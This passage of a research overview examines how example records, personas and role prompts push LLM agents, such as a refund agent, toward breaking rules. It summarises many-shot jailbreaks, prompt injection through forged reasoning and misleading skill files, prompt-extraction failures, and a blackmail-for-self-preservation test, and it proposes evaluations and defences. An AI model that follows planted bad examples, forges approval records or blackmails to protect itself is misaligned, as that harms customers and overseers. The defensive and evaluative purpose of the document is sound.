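The second study by Berczi and colleagues, published in June 2026, introduced a test called Personascope. It has 30 items, each with a prompt and a marking guide for a judge model, GPT-4.1. The scores feed two main measures, both running from 0 to 1:

- Persona-adoption depth measures how firmly a model presents itself as the persona. It covers whether the model gives the persona's name, denies being an AI, admits to playing a part, and keeps up the character when someone asks it to stop.
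- Value drift measures how far the persona moves the model towards harm. It covers refusals of dangerous requests, answers to moral questions, and whether the model defends claims that make sense only in character.

The researchers induced personas in four ways: with examples, with a system prompt, with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of data), and with fine-tuning that tied the persona to a tag. They used Voldemort, Darth Vader, Stalin and Marie Curie. These are the results for Voldemort on GPT-4.1, including a shorter version of the system prompt:

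| How the model received the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt with the name and an instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four main methods made the model say that it was Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples refused, while the version with the full system prompt gave advice in character. A retailer that tested its agent only by asking who it was would miss this kind of difference.

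The two system prompts also matter for how a deployer writes a role. The name alone gave the model a firm identity, but adding the instruction to answer in character more than tripled the value drift. "You are a refund agent" resembles the shorter prompt. Adding "handle every case as an experienced refund agent would" might make the model's behavior reflect more of what it associates with the job, whether care or a habit of cutting corners.

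Models differed greatly. With a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an adoption depth of 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama, and examples barely changed Claude. Claude rarely refused the questions about identity, so it generally answered them as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's training is a likely reason, but they didn't test this. Three of their four personas were villains, and a model that doesn't readily adopt a persona like Voldemort may still adopt an ordinary job role.

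No combination of model, persona and method produced high value drift with low adoption. But the examples in this study were biographical and none showed the harmful conduct, so the result doesn't establish that an agent that still sounds like itself is behaving normally. An agent that sees a record of an unapproved payment could copy the action without adopting a persona, much as models can copy a format without complying with a harmful request. Value drift also counts only movement towards harm, which is why Curie scored close to zero however deeply a model adopted her. The measure might therefore not detect a refund agent that became slightly too generous in its approvals.

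### Why the two studies disagree about values

In the first study, 32 harmless facts sharply lowered Llama's alignment score. In the second, 32 examples produced a value drift of only 0.09 on GPT-4.1. The contrast is partly due to the different models, since GPT-4.1's score also fell much less than Llama's in the first study. But the models can't explain all of it, because Llama's response to examples in Personascope looked broadly like GPT-4.1's.

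The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. The first study relied on open questions, which leave a model free to express a dictator's views. Personascope also includes plainly dangerous requests, which models are heavily trained to refuse. A persona could change a model's opinions without changing its refusals. Even within the first study, Llama's fall shrank from about 39 points to 17 when the number of questions rose from five to 38.

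Differences in scoring widen the gap further. The first study averaged alignment scores over its questions, whereas value drift combines six components. Suppose a persona raised the two components based on open moral questions by 0.2 each and left the other four at zero. If all six counted equally, value drift would be about 0.07, not far from the measured 0.09. The personas also differed, and Voldemort's views on everyday questions may be less clear to a model than Hitler's.

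The results are compatible because examples can alter what a model says about values more easily than they overcome a trained refusal. Paying $340 without approval falls between the two, since it breaks a written rule but looks nothing like the dangerous requests that safety training concentrates on. Neither study shows whether examples would lead an agent to make such a payment.

Both sets of numbers are also rough. Most Personascope settings had only eight samples per prompt, although the four main Voldemort results had 32. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same adoption scores but scored value drift for the full system prompt at 0.58 instead of 0.64.

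Question wording mattered much more than the choice of judge. On one item, a leading question produced the expected answer 80% of the time, while an open question never did. On another, switching from the leading to the open question reduced how often the model acknowledged its situation from 95% to 45%. The main results use the open questions.

### Is the model only playing along?

A reader who tried to reproduce the first study using Llama found that the model often recognized the purpose of the examples. Given 15 questions and answers, it wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. The reader suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a role, in which case the experiment would reveal little about how models select a persona.

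The researchers had seen the same thing and agreed that personas from examples are largely role-play, but replied that the model still takes on the character and, in many cases, its typical behaviour. The main difference with fine-tuning may be that the model no longer treats the character as a part it is playing. The reader had also put all the examples into a single user message, which may have made them look more like a puzzle than like the model's own earlier replies.

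Sturgeon and colleagues provide some support for the role-play view. They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using Llama's activations, then applied it while the model played figures such as Charles Darwin. Prompts and examples changed what the model said much more than they changed the classifier's readings. Even a model fine-tuned on a character's answers stood by that character's outdated beliefs only 14.2% of the time when a user asked whether it was sure. As Darwin, for example, the model asserted that light travels through an invisible aether, then withdrew the claim, saying he was no physicist. The classifier may partly detect how plausible a statement sounds, so its readings aren't a direct measure of belief.

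This distinction matters less once an agent can act. If the refund agent treats its six bad records as a cue to play a careless colleague, it still pays out the money. Role-play may be easier to interrupt, though the customer who wants $340 has no reason to interrupt it. In Personascope, the personas that came from examples tended to collapse when someone asked the model to step out of character.

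Another reader wondered whether the effect would be weaker in a robot, whose cameras would constantly give it evidence that it wasn't Hitler. An agent with tools gets similar evidence from order details and payment logs. In the retailer's case, though, this evidence shows only that the agent handles refunds, not whether it handles them carefully.

### Roles fade during long conversations

The balance between role and examples may also change during a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional characters and ran each conversation for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were made up of ordinary requests, such as planning a trip or finding a recipe.

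The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the model had tasks to do. Their knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and their personality scores moved towards those of the same model without a persona. Larger models kept more of the character but still lost some of it. The conversations were well within the models' context limits, so the instructions assigning the character were still in context.

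At first, models with a persona were more likely than models without one to answer harmful requests, but as the persona faded they refused more of them and approached the default. A refund agent could instead become less careful as its role fades, if the role is what makes it careful. Fading may also change it less, because its role is much closer to a model's ordinary manner than a vampire's is. The experiment used no job roles and no records of bad conduct, so it can't show whether the refund records would gain influence as the role faded.

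Models can also drift from their usual assistant persona without being assigned a character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found only slight drift in conversations about coding and writing, but much more in conversations that resembled therapy or were about philosophy. A long exchange with a distressed customer might therefore affect the refund agent more than a routine return would.

The closest evidence for agents with tools is *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 real working sessions, mostly in programming. The researchers copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so that the question couldn't affect the work. A model that had earlier said it had no preferences might now name Python as its favourite language. This change usually appeared early and didn't build up steadily, and the models still identified themselves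 as AI assistants.

With a real session in its context, a model filled in the details of its next tool call more accurately, probably because the session contained the file names and errors it needed. A less assistant-like manner therefore didn't mean worse work. The size of the change in manner depended heavily on the judge, and across all the sessions the judges disagreed even about its average direction.

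### A test for the refund agent

The retailer can use the same copying method to check manner and conduct independently. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) is a useful model for checking conduct. It has 132 customer-service cases with a written policy, prepared tool results and a correct outcome fixed in advance, and its simulated customers react to a refusal in different ways.

1. Prepare two versions of the agent with the same role line. Give one the six records of unapproved payments and the other six records of the same cases in which the agent asked for approval. The role line shouldn't invite exceptions. One of the retail personas in *DRIP-R* (2026) may bend small rules to please a customer, and an agent with that description could skip approval because of its instructions.
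2. Make a copy of each version and ask it who it is and how it handles refunds. Use open questions, since a question such as "Are you the kind of agent who skips approval?" suggests its own answer. Record the identity, the tone and the rule the agent states, then discard the copy.
3. Make a fresh copy and send the $340 request. Have the customer object once if the agent says that it needs approval. Check the tool log for the approval.
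4. Send a $140 request to another copy. The agent should pay this one without asking, so the result will reveal an agent that appears careful only because it has stopped paying anyone.
5. Repeat the questions and both requests on copies from late in a long conversation.

If the bad records make the agent breezier but it still asks for approval, they have changed its manner, and the retailer can decide whether that is acceptable. If the agent asks for approval less often, the records have changed its conduct, even if it still sounds careful.

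The number of runs matters most when none of them goes wrong. After eight runs with no unapproved payments, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still 31%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 clean runs, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

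## Testing a role-based agent against harmful examples

If the refund agent completes 300 runs without a failure when its context contains six bad records, it could still fail with more. A retailer can accumulate hundreds of past cases, and an outsider may plant bad examples among them. Most research on large numbers of harmful examples uses chat models that either answer or refuse a dangerous question. Paying a refund without approval is a different kind of failure, but the chat experiments give the best measurements of how the effect of bad examples grows with their number.

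### Many-shot jailbreaking in 2024

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A many-shot jailbreak fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the attacker's real question. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this attack on five models, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256.

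The effect grew smoothly enough to fit a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is high when harmful answers are unlikely, so it measures resistance. C sets its overall height, α sets how fast it falls as examples accumulate, and K is its floor. This α is not the one in the formula for the crossover point.

Suppose the answer is a single word and, using invented values, C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With 16 examples, resistance is 4/√16 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. If more safety training doubles C, the attacker needs 64 examples to reach the same probability. If training halves α instead, the attacker needs 256, and if it reduces α to zero, extra examples stop helping.

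Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training raised C and left α roughly unchanged, as did training directly on attacks of up to ten examples. The models became harder to jailbreak with short prompts, but none of the training methods removed the effect of longer ones. Larger models needed fewer examples because they were generally better at learning from their context.

One experiment tested whether harmful examples need to match the topic of the request. The researchers asked for help with deception after showing examples from other harmful topics. Examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. Most of the other categories they tested showed the same pattern. A plausible reason is that examples about discrimination alone fit the rule "this assistant answers questions about discrimination",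 while varied examples fit few rules other than "this assistant answers anything".

By analogy, forty records of careless code review might barely affect a refund agent, while forty records of skipped checks across code review, travel expenses and hiring might affect it a good deal. The experiment didn't assign jobs to the models, so it didn't test whether it matters how closely the examples match an agent's role.

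### Whether the examples matter at all

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) came to a very different conclusion, finding that success depended mainly on the length of the context and little on the topic of the examples. They filled the contexts of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with up to 128,000 tokens of various material and then asked 50 clearly harmful questions. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler text could work.

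Kim and colleagues suggest that the disagreement about topic may come from the source of the examples. They used public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new examples, which may have been less familiar to the target models.

Another problem is that Kim and colleagues' main experiments opened with an instruction that pushed the model towards harmful answers. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, though their resistance weakened somewhat near the maximum length. So the experiments may show that a long context makes a model less able to resist a bad instruction, which is worrying but isn't the same as learning from bad examples.

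Still, the result shows a gap in the obvious test, which compares the refund agent's behavior with no records to its behavior with a hundred bad ones. If the agent behaves well without the records and badly with them, the cause could be either their content or the amount of text. To tell which, the retailer needs a third set of runs with a hundred ordinary records of the same length.

### How newer models fare

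Developers have worked extensively on jailbreaks since 2024. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also describes Astra as more resistant over long interactions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were against prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5 handled harmful requests about as well as its predecessor.

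These are real improvements by the companies' own measurements, although Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. The results combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show whether the power law still holds or how steep it is now.

According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than it did without a system prompt. An evaluator should therefore test an agent with the exact system prompt it will use when deployed, because testing the model without that prompt could underestimate the agent's safety or, if the role is badly written, overestimate it.

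### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

A real store of cases is mostly ordinary work with some bad records among it. Dai and Patel, whose experiment on copied openings came up earlier, built their study around mixtures of this kind. All their examples showed an assistant giving a helpful answer, but some of the requests were harmless and others harmful. They tested three hypotheses about what a model learns from the mixture:

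- Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns that the assistant helps with everything, so only the total number of examples matters.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the harmful examples matter, because the model already helps with harmless requests and learns nothing from seeing it happen.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter. Harmless examples could make the model more willing to comply with a harmful request (amplification) or less willing (dilution).

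The researchers gave four models 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random draws of examples, and used a classifier to label each response as a refusal or not. Any response not labeled a refusal counted as compliance, which would include vague or useless answers.

The first test held the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples and varied the harmful share from none to all. If only the total mattered, compliance should have stayed flat at each size. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance varied significantly at every size and generally rose with the harmful share. In GPT-OSS, compliance stayed low throughout, with small but significant differences at most sizes. These results rule out the total-count hypothesis, at least for Llama, OLMo and Gemma. The result for GPT-OSS is less clear because the differences disappeared with one of the other collections of harmless examples.

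Next, the researchers held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted this regression to the results:

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. The harmful-count hypothesis predicts that β₂ is zero. A negative value means dilution and a positive one means amplification. The last column below converts each β₂ into the effect of adding 31 harmless examples to a context that had none:

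| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | −46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | −50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | +12% |

For Gemma, halving the odds would reduce a compliance rate of 50% to 33%. That is a useful reduction, given that the examples have nothing to do with safety, but many answers would still be harmful. The increase in GPT-OSS is small, and it is less certain than its p-value of 0.011 suggests because the regression pools about 42,000 answers to the same 1,404 requests, which aren't fully independent observations.

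Dai and Patel think that harmless examples reinforce Llama and Gemma's role as helpful and harmless assistants. A simpler explanation is that the extra examples only weaken the effect of the harmful ones. One result for Llama favours the first explanation. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, its compliance was 10.5 points lower than with no examples. Weakening the effect of the harmful examples could at most bring compliance back to that no-example level.

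A mixed context can also make a model look safer than it is. An evaluator who adds a few bad records to a large collection of good ones and sees refusals go up might conclude that the bad records are harmless.

The subject of the harmless examples hardly mattered. The researchers tried general chat, harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and harmless rewrites of the harmful requests that kept their sentence structure. The trends were the same for all models except GPT-OSS. They depended on whether the assistant in the examples had helped with something harmful, even when the harmless requests were worded like harmful ones.

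The study did not vary the assigned role or compare harmful examples from inside and outside the field of the final request, so it can't show whether a refund agent would be more vulnerable to harmful examples from other refund agents. None of its examples showed the assistant refusing, so it also doesn't test how well records of colleagues asking for approval would offset records of colleagues who didn't.

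### Order and training stage

With 32 examples of each kind, compliance was highest when all the harmful examples came just before the final request, lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came at the beginning or in the middle. Moving the harmful examples from first to last raised compliance by 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo, but barely changed it for GPT-OSS.

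The position of the harmful examples still mattered a good deal for Gemma when there were fewer of them. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time if the harmful ones came last and between 22% and 32% of the time in every other arrangement. Dai and Patel put the harmful examples last when they measured dilution, so their estimates of β₂ apply to that order.

This could be a problem for the retailer, because software that retrieves past cases often puts the closest match nearest to the new request, where it has the most influence on the agent. If the closest match to a $340 refund is an unapproved $310 refund, the worst record goes in that position.

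Dai and Patel also looked at when in training a model learns to keep the two kinds of example apart. They repeated the test at three stages, using the intermediate versions that OLMo's developers publish. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, β₂ was +0.092, meaning that 31 harmless examples raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. β₂ was −0.011 after direct preference optimization and −0.012 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and neither value was significantly different from zero.

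An early version of OLMo seems to have treated helpfulness as one general habit, and the change away from this coincided with training on preferred and rejected answers. This is only one family of models, and its training stages always came in the same order, so any further training might have had the same effect. The result still suggests that a company that fine-tunes its own agent on records of good service should repeat its safety tests afterwards, because such training resembles the first stage.

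### Copying the opening without the compliance

The earlier results on openings showed that Llama often copies a format while refusing and that Gemma almost never does. Changing the share of harmful examples shows more clearly that copying a format is separate from complying. As the harmful share rose from a quarter to three quarters, Llama's compliance went from 10.5 points below its starting level to 17 points above, while it opened with "Answer:" 86% to 92% of the time. Gemma's compliance rose by 34 to 42 points in the same tests, but it used that opening in less than 3% of its answers.

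So if the refund agent never uses its colleagues' phrase "Case closed", that isn't evidence that it has ignored how they handle approvals.

The wording of the examples can also raise or lower harmful compliance. When every example began with "Sure I can help with that!", compliance rose by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but fell by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that Gemma may have recognized the phrase as a sign of a familiar kind of attack, or that the phrase may have disrupted the way it normally answers. If an evaluator writes all the test records in one style, a reassuring result could depend on that style, so it is better to use real records, or at least to vary the style.

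### Text in a familiar voice

Message labels are supposed to identify the speaker to a model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models instead rely heavily on style, so they give text that sounds like a trusted source some of that source's authority. The paper uses "role" to mean the message label (such as user, tool or the model's own reasoning), not an assigned job.

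To measure this, the researchers put identical passages of web text under each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's activations. Because the text was the same under every label, the classifier could only learn how the labels affected the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. In gpt-oss-20b, the classifier gave passages of the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was still 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as coming from the user.

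This confusion made the models easier to attack. Six models that had refused nearly all harmful requests complied about 60% of the time when the researchers added forged passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. When another model reworded the passages to remove the style but keep the argument, the attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate ranged from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most.

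Rewording a passage to change its style may also make it clumsier and less persuasive, but the classifier results support the same conclusion. Anil and colleagues had already seen a related effect when they replaced the usual speaker labels in a long prompt with unfamiliar ones. The model's internal representation of the new labels gradually came to resemble that of the usual ones.

This could be a problem for agents that learn from stored records. If the same underlying model produced a record, the thoughts in it are in the same voice as the refund agent's own reasoning. The thought "The customer has waited long enough, so I will issue the refund now" might then influence the agent more than a line in a report saying that a colleague paid without approval, even though both describe the same event.

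Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning and planted commands, not demonstrations, but their result suggests another confound in any comparison of roles. Records from the agent's own job may influence it more because they sound like the agent. In that case, records from another job would influence it just as much if the same model had written them. The retailer can check this by running the same bad cases twice, once as original traces and once as plain third-person summaries.

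### Misleading files in ordinary work

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that take actions rather than only chat. It used 155 versions of 47 ordinary tasks in which an agent follows a skill file. In each version, the skill file or the material around it was misleading. The user's request stayed harmless, and the bad influence came from guidance, notes, stored memories or helper programs that looked like a normal part of the job. After each run, a script searched the files and logs for evidence that the agent had done the unsafe thing.

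The researchers tested nine combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. The unsafe action occurred in 15.5% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and in 50.3% with GLM-5.1 in Codex, and the other seven combinations fell in between. The framework sometimes mattered as much as the model. GLM-5.1's rate was only 33.5% in Claude Code, whereas MiniMax-M2.7's was about the same in both frameworks. A model's safety score alone is therefore a poor predictor of how safe an agent built on it will be.

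Agents were most vulnerable when they had to decide what to believe. Attacks succeeded 58.7% of the time on average in cases that relied on misplaced trust in examples, summaries or retrieved material, and 19.2% of the time in cases that required tampered software to run. The group that includes misleading examples has only seven cases and also covers misleading sources and rules, so it is too small to give a reliable rate for examples alone. Many cases also combined several files.

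Task success did not indicate safety. Codex with GPT-5.5 had the highest task success of all the combinations, at 42.6%, but took the unsafe action in 41.8% of cases. On a subset of 60 cases, the misleading material reduced the full-task success of Codex with GPT-5.4 from 50.0% to 31.7%, but some runs completed the task perfectly and still included the unsafe action.

### Why bad refunds don't look harmful

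In Dai and Patel's experiment, models told harmful examples apart by the request, because a question about hurting someone is recognisable whatever the assistant replies. The refund agent can't do this, because asking for $340 back for a broken coffee machine is a reasonable request. The record of an unapproved payment pairs a harmless request with a helpful, polite response, so it would count as a harmless example under Dai and Patel's definitions.

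A proper refund of $180 and an improper refund of $310 can read almost identically, with the same greeting, order lookup and closing thanks. The only fault in the improper one is a missing step, and a refusal classifier would flag neither. The training that makes newer models resist jailbreaks may not help much here. Harmless examples, which protected Gemma, may not help much either.

Misconduct from outside an agent's domain is probably easier for it to spot. If a refund agent finds records of engineers putting payment software live without a second signature, the subject itself is out of place. This is a reason to test examples from both inside and outside the domain, and not to treat a good result on outside examples as evidence about how the agent handles inside ones.

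### A sequence of tests for the refund agent

The retailer should work in a copy of its system in which the payment tool moves no money, using the real system prompt, tools and reasoning settings. Every set of runs ends with the same $340 request. Suppose it does 200 runs for each row below, with forty records of similar total length wherever there are records. The results are invented:

| Records in the context | Files a copy in "Maple" | Pays $340 without approval |
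|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary refunds, handled correctly | 0% | 0% |
| The same refunds, with a copy filed in "Maple" | 85% | 0% |
| Refunds paid without a required approval | 0% | 24% |
| Code changes made without a required signature | 0% | 3% |
| Skipped checks from eight other fields | 0% | 15% |

The first two rows are baselines. The first shows what the agent does by default, and the second shows how the length of forty records alone affects it. If the agent made unapproved payments in the second row, the retailer would have a problem with long contexts or with its instructions, even without bad examples.

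The third row uses the harmless marker from the test of role match to check whether the agent follows its records at all. Without this check, a zero in the later rows could mean either that the agent resists bad examples or that it ignores all its records. An agent that copies the marker 85% of the time but never skips approval is following its records and resisting the harmful ones.

The last three rows contain the harmful examples. The refund records are clearly dangerous. The code-review records led to only 6 unapproved payments in 200 runs, but this is probably not chance, because the ordinary records led to none. The varied set has a much larger effect than code review alone, as the 2024 results on topic would suggest. An evaluator who tested only code review would have wrongly concluded that examples of misconduct from other settings are nearly harmless.

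Isolating the effect of a matching role requires the factorial test, because the gap between refund and code-review records can also reflect other differences between them. Knowing that ordinary-looking refund records are the worst case may still be enough to decide whether to deploy the agent.

After the pure sets, the retailer should try realistic mixtures, such as four bad records among thirty-six good ones. It should test each mixture with the bad records first, last and scattered. It should also sometimes change the final request to one that needs a different check, such as a returns label that requires proof of identity. If refund records lead the agent to skip that check too, their effect extends beyond refunds.

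Each run needs one score for what the agent did, taken from the tool log, and another for what it said. If the agent tried to pay without approval and the software blocked the payment, the attempt still counts as a failure of the agent.

Evaluators need to check what the agent says against the log of what it did, because the same action can mean different things depending on what the agent says about it. An agent that pays without approval and tells the customer so has adopted its colleagues' habit. An agent that pays without approval and writes "approved by supervisor" has also created a false record, which the retailer's memory system may later retrieve as an example of good work. An agent that promises the refund but sends the case to a supervisor has followed the rule but misled the customer. Someone who read only the transcripts would think the second agent had behaved best.

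## Protecting a role-based agent from bad examples

A retailer whose refund agent fails those tests can rewrite the role text, add protective examples, retrain the model or limit what the payment software accepts. Changes to the prompt or the model can only make an unapproved $340 payment less likely, but a limit in the payment software can block it regardless of how the agent behaves.

### Role text as a safety measure

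A few words of role text can make a model noticeably safer. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, argue that a role such as "judge" gives a model both a set of values and a sense of how to apply them to the case at hand. A list of principles supplies only values, and no list covers every case. They write the model's answer y under a role r as

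P(y | x, r) = P(y | x, v, c)

where x is the request, v the values and c the understanding of the situation that comes with the role. Their proof that roles beat lists of principles assumes an ideal role with exactly the right v and c. It explains why a good role could help, but it can't show that any real role does.

The researchers used a short system prompt to tell the model that in private life it was also, for example, a mother, and that it would not answer against that role's values and professional conduct. They tried 29 roles on Qwen3-8B. Without a role, 54.0% of its answers on a safety benchmark were safe. With one, between 73.0% (legislator and arbitrator) and 78.5% (mother, school principal and three others) were safe. Having a role mattered much more than which role it was. Since the prompts shared the sentence about values and conduct, that sentence may account for much of the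 improvement.

Zhou and colleagues also tried roles in a test by Anthropic in which an agent can blackmail someone to protect itself. In a scenario about an extramarital affair, the role of school principal cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. In a scenario about bribery, the roles of principal and mother together cut it from 36% to 8%. These figures are for the best role in each scenario, so a role chosen in advance might do worse. The tests included no examples of other agents blackmailing anyone, so they don't show whether a role keeps an agent from following bad examples.

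On a set of jailbreaks called WildJailbreak, role text alone did much less for DeepSeek-V3:

| Protection | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| Role text | 59.0% |
| Written principles | 53.2% |
| Six examples of safe answers | 33.0% |
| Written principles, with critics | 32.0% |
| Role text, with critics | 3.6% |

A critic is a separate call to the model, with its own role prompt, to accept or reject a draft answer. If it rejects the draft, it explains why and the model tries again, up to twice in these tests. On Qwen3-8B, two roles with two rounds of criticism added about 0.7 seconds to an answer that otherwise took 3.7. The benchmarks counted only unsafe answers, so they don't show how many reasonable requests the critics would have blocked.

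The refund agent's role text should state how the retailer wants it to behave, for example "you are a refund agent who gets a supervisor's approval for anything above $200". Telling it to act like a typical refund agent is riskier, because the model may associate the job with bending rules to please customers. The retailer could also add a critic, in the role of a supervisor, to check each payment before it is sent. The critic should see the policy, the planned payment and the approval log, but not the six bad records, which could influence it too. If it saw only the agent's message to the customer, it might accept the words "approved by supervisor" as proof.

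Role text probably works by lowering the agent's initial probability of skipping approval. If so, it would take more bad records before the agent starts skipping approval, but enough of them could still override the role text.

### Telling the model which text has priority

Deployers can also tell the agent that its system prompt overrides everything else in the context. This helps only if the model can follow that order of priority, and models from 2024 often couldn't. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 cases involving instructions from system prompts, users, earlier conversation and tool results. The correct response was always to follow the highest-priority source.

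GPT-4o scored 91.9 when the instructions came in a single message without conflict, but 70.0 when instructions from different sources conflicted. Qwen-2 72B fell from 87.6 to 47.8, and Llama-3.1-70B from 92.3 to 14.0. The models could do the tasks without conflict, so the drop came from how they handled it.

In one task, which resembles the $200 limit, the system prompt told the model to grant access only to someone with the correct password, and an attacker tried to talk it into granting access anyway. GPT-4o refused in 91.2% of these cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 24.4%. GPT-4o scored lower, about 63, when a tool result contained the conflicting instruction.

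AI companies have since trained their models on such conflicts, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful for testing a new model. An evaluator should try both mild and forceful wording, because how strictly an instruction was worded affected whether the models followed it.

A model that ranks instructions well should ignore a customer's attachment that claims refund agents can now approve $500. The six records are a different problem because they contain no instruction to rank, and the benchmark didn't test demonstrations. The retailer could add a line about them to the system prompt, such as "past cases show what colleagues did and do not change the limit". This takes little effort, but a similar instruction barely helped in an experiment on computer-using agents.

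### Worked examples of spotting a risk

*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) tested agents that read screenshots and then click or type. An attacker added a fake pop-up window to the screen, telling the agent to click on it. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o 58.3% of the time. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups reduced this only to 53.8%, and some agents explained that the pop-up was a legitimate link. Adding a few worked examples reduced it to 5.1%.

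Each defensive example paired a screen containing a trap with a good response. The response began with a "Risk/Distraction Analysis" that listed what to ignore, then gave an action. Other examples showed ordinary screens where the analysis found nothing unusual, so that the agent wouldn't become suspicious of everything. On tasks without an attack, the success rate rose from 40.3% to 45.8%, perhaps because the examples also showed the agent how to do the work.

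Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time when the agent analysed the risk before planning its action, compared with 5.7% when it planned first. In one failure, the agent decided to click on a pop-up, then noted that the window was unusual but argued that clicking fitted the task.

A single defensive example cut the attacks' success rate to 2.2%. Examples that showed a different style of window or a different trick cut it to 6.4%, so they needn't match the attack closely. Yang and colleagues also tested hidden form fields that trick agents into entering private information. Examples reduced the success rate of three versions of this attack from 41.5–42.7% to 3.5–17.0%. A plain instruction increased it in all three, slightly in two and to 52.6% in the other.

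A retailer could write similar examples for refunds. In one, the agent notes that the refund is $310, the limit is $200 and the log shows no approval, then asks a supervisor. In another, it notes that $140 is within the limit and pays immediately. The analysis should come before any decision, since an agent that has already decided to pay may look for reasons to justify paying.

A pop-up looks out of place, but a record of an unapproved refund looks like ordinary work. An example that teaches the agent to look for anything strange probably wouldn't help, though one that teaches it to compare the refund amount with the limit might. Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 on misleading screens, not on demonstrations of misconduct, so nobody knows how well a few careful examples would protect an agent against forty careless ones.

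### Examples in the agent's own role

The retailer also has to decide who should appear in these protective examples. Rupprecht, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *RAGs to Riches*, tried to keep Llama-3.1-8B in character when hostile users asked it to write code, translate text or reveal its instructions. The model played five public figures, including Donald Trump and Ellen DeGeneres. Its prompt contained transcribed quotations, catchphrases sorted by when to use them, and about 100 words of invented text, including lines in which the character refused such requests. The researchers compared this with a standard set of demonstrations and with no demonstrations.

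They measured uptake by the share of the answer's tokens that also appeared in the demonstrations:

IOO = |R ∩ f(X)| / |f(X)|

where R is the set of tokens in the demonstrations and f(X) the set in the answer. In the tests with hostile users, it was 12.4% with the new prompt and 9.3% with the standard demonstrations, an increase of about a third.

It is less clear that the new prompt kept the model in character. On openly hostile requests, a GPT judge gave it 71 votes and each alternative 23, but a Qwen judge split its votes almost evenly, at 129, 126 and 125. The votes are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes them in one place as choices of the answer most likely to come from a language model and in another as choices of the most human answer.

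The clearest result came when a user asked the Trump character to explain its starting prompt. All three versions did so, against their instructions. One version had been given protective examples, two of which showed Trump refusing to reveal the prompt. The examples led the model to answer in Trump's voice but did not make it refuse.

Two features of the prompt may explain this failure. It included the line "All restrictions lifted", which contradicted the ban on revealing the prompt. The examples also left out the other speaker, so they showed the character's refusals but not the requests. A protective example for the refund agent should therefore include the customer's request, the limit, the wait for approval and the final reply. A line such as "I never skip approval" could make the agent sound careful without making it act more carefully.

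Rupprecht and colleagues took every demonstration from the character the model was playing, so they didn't test whether examples from an agent's own role protect it better than examples from other roles. For now, the main reason to use refund agents in the examples is that those examples also match the task.

### One safe example after the request

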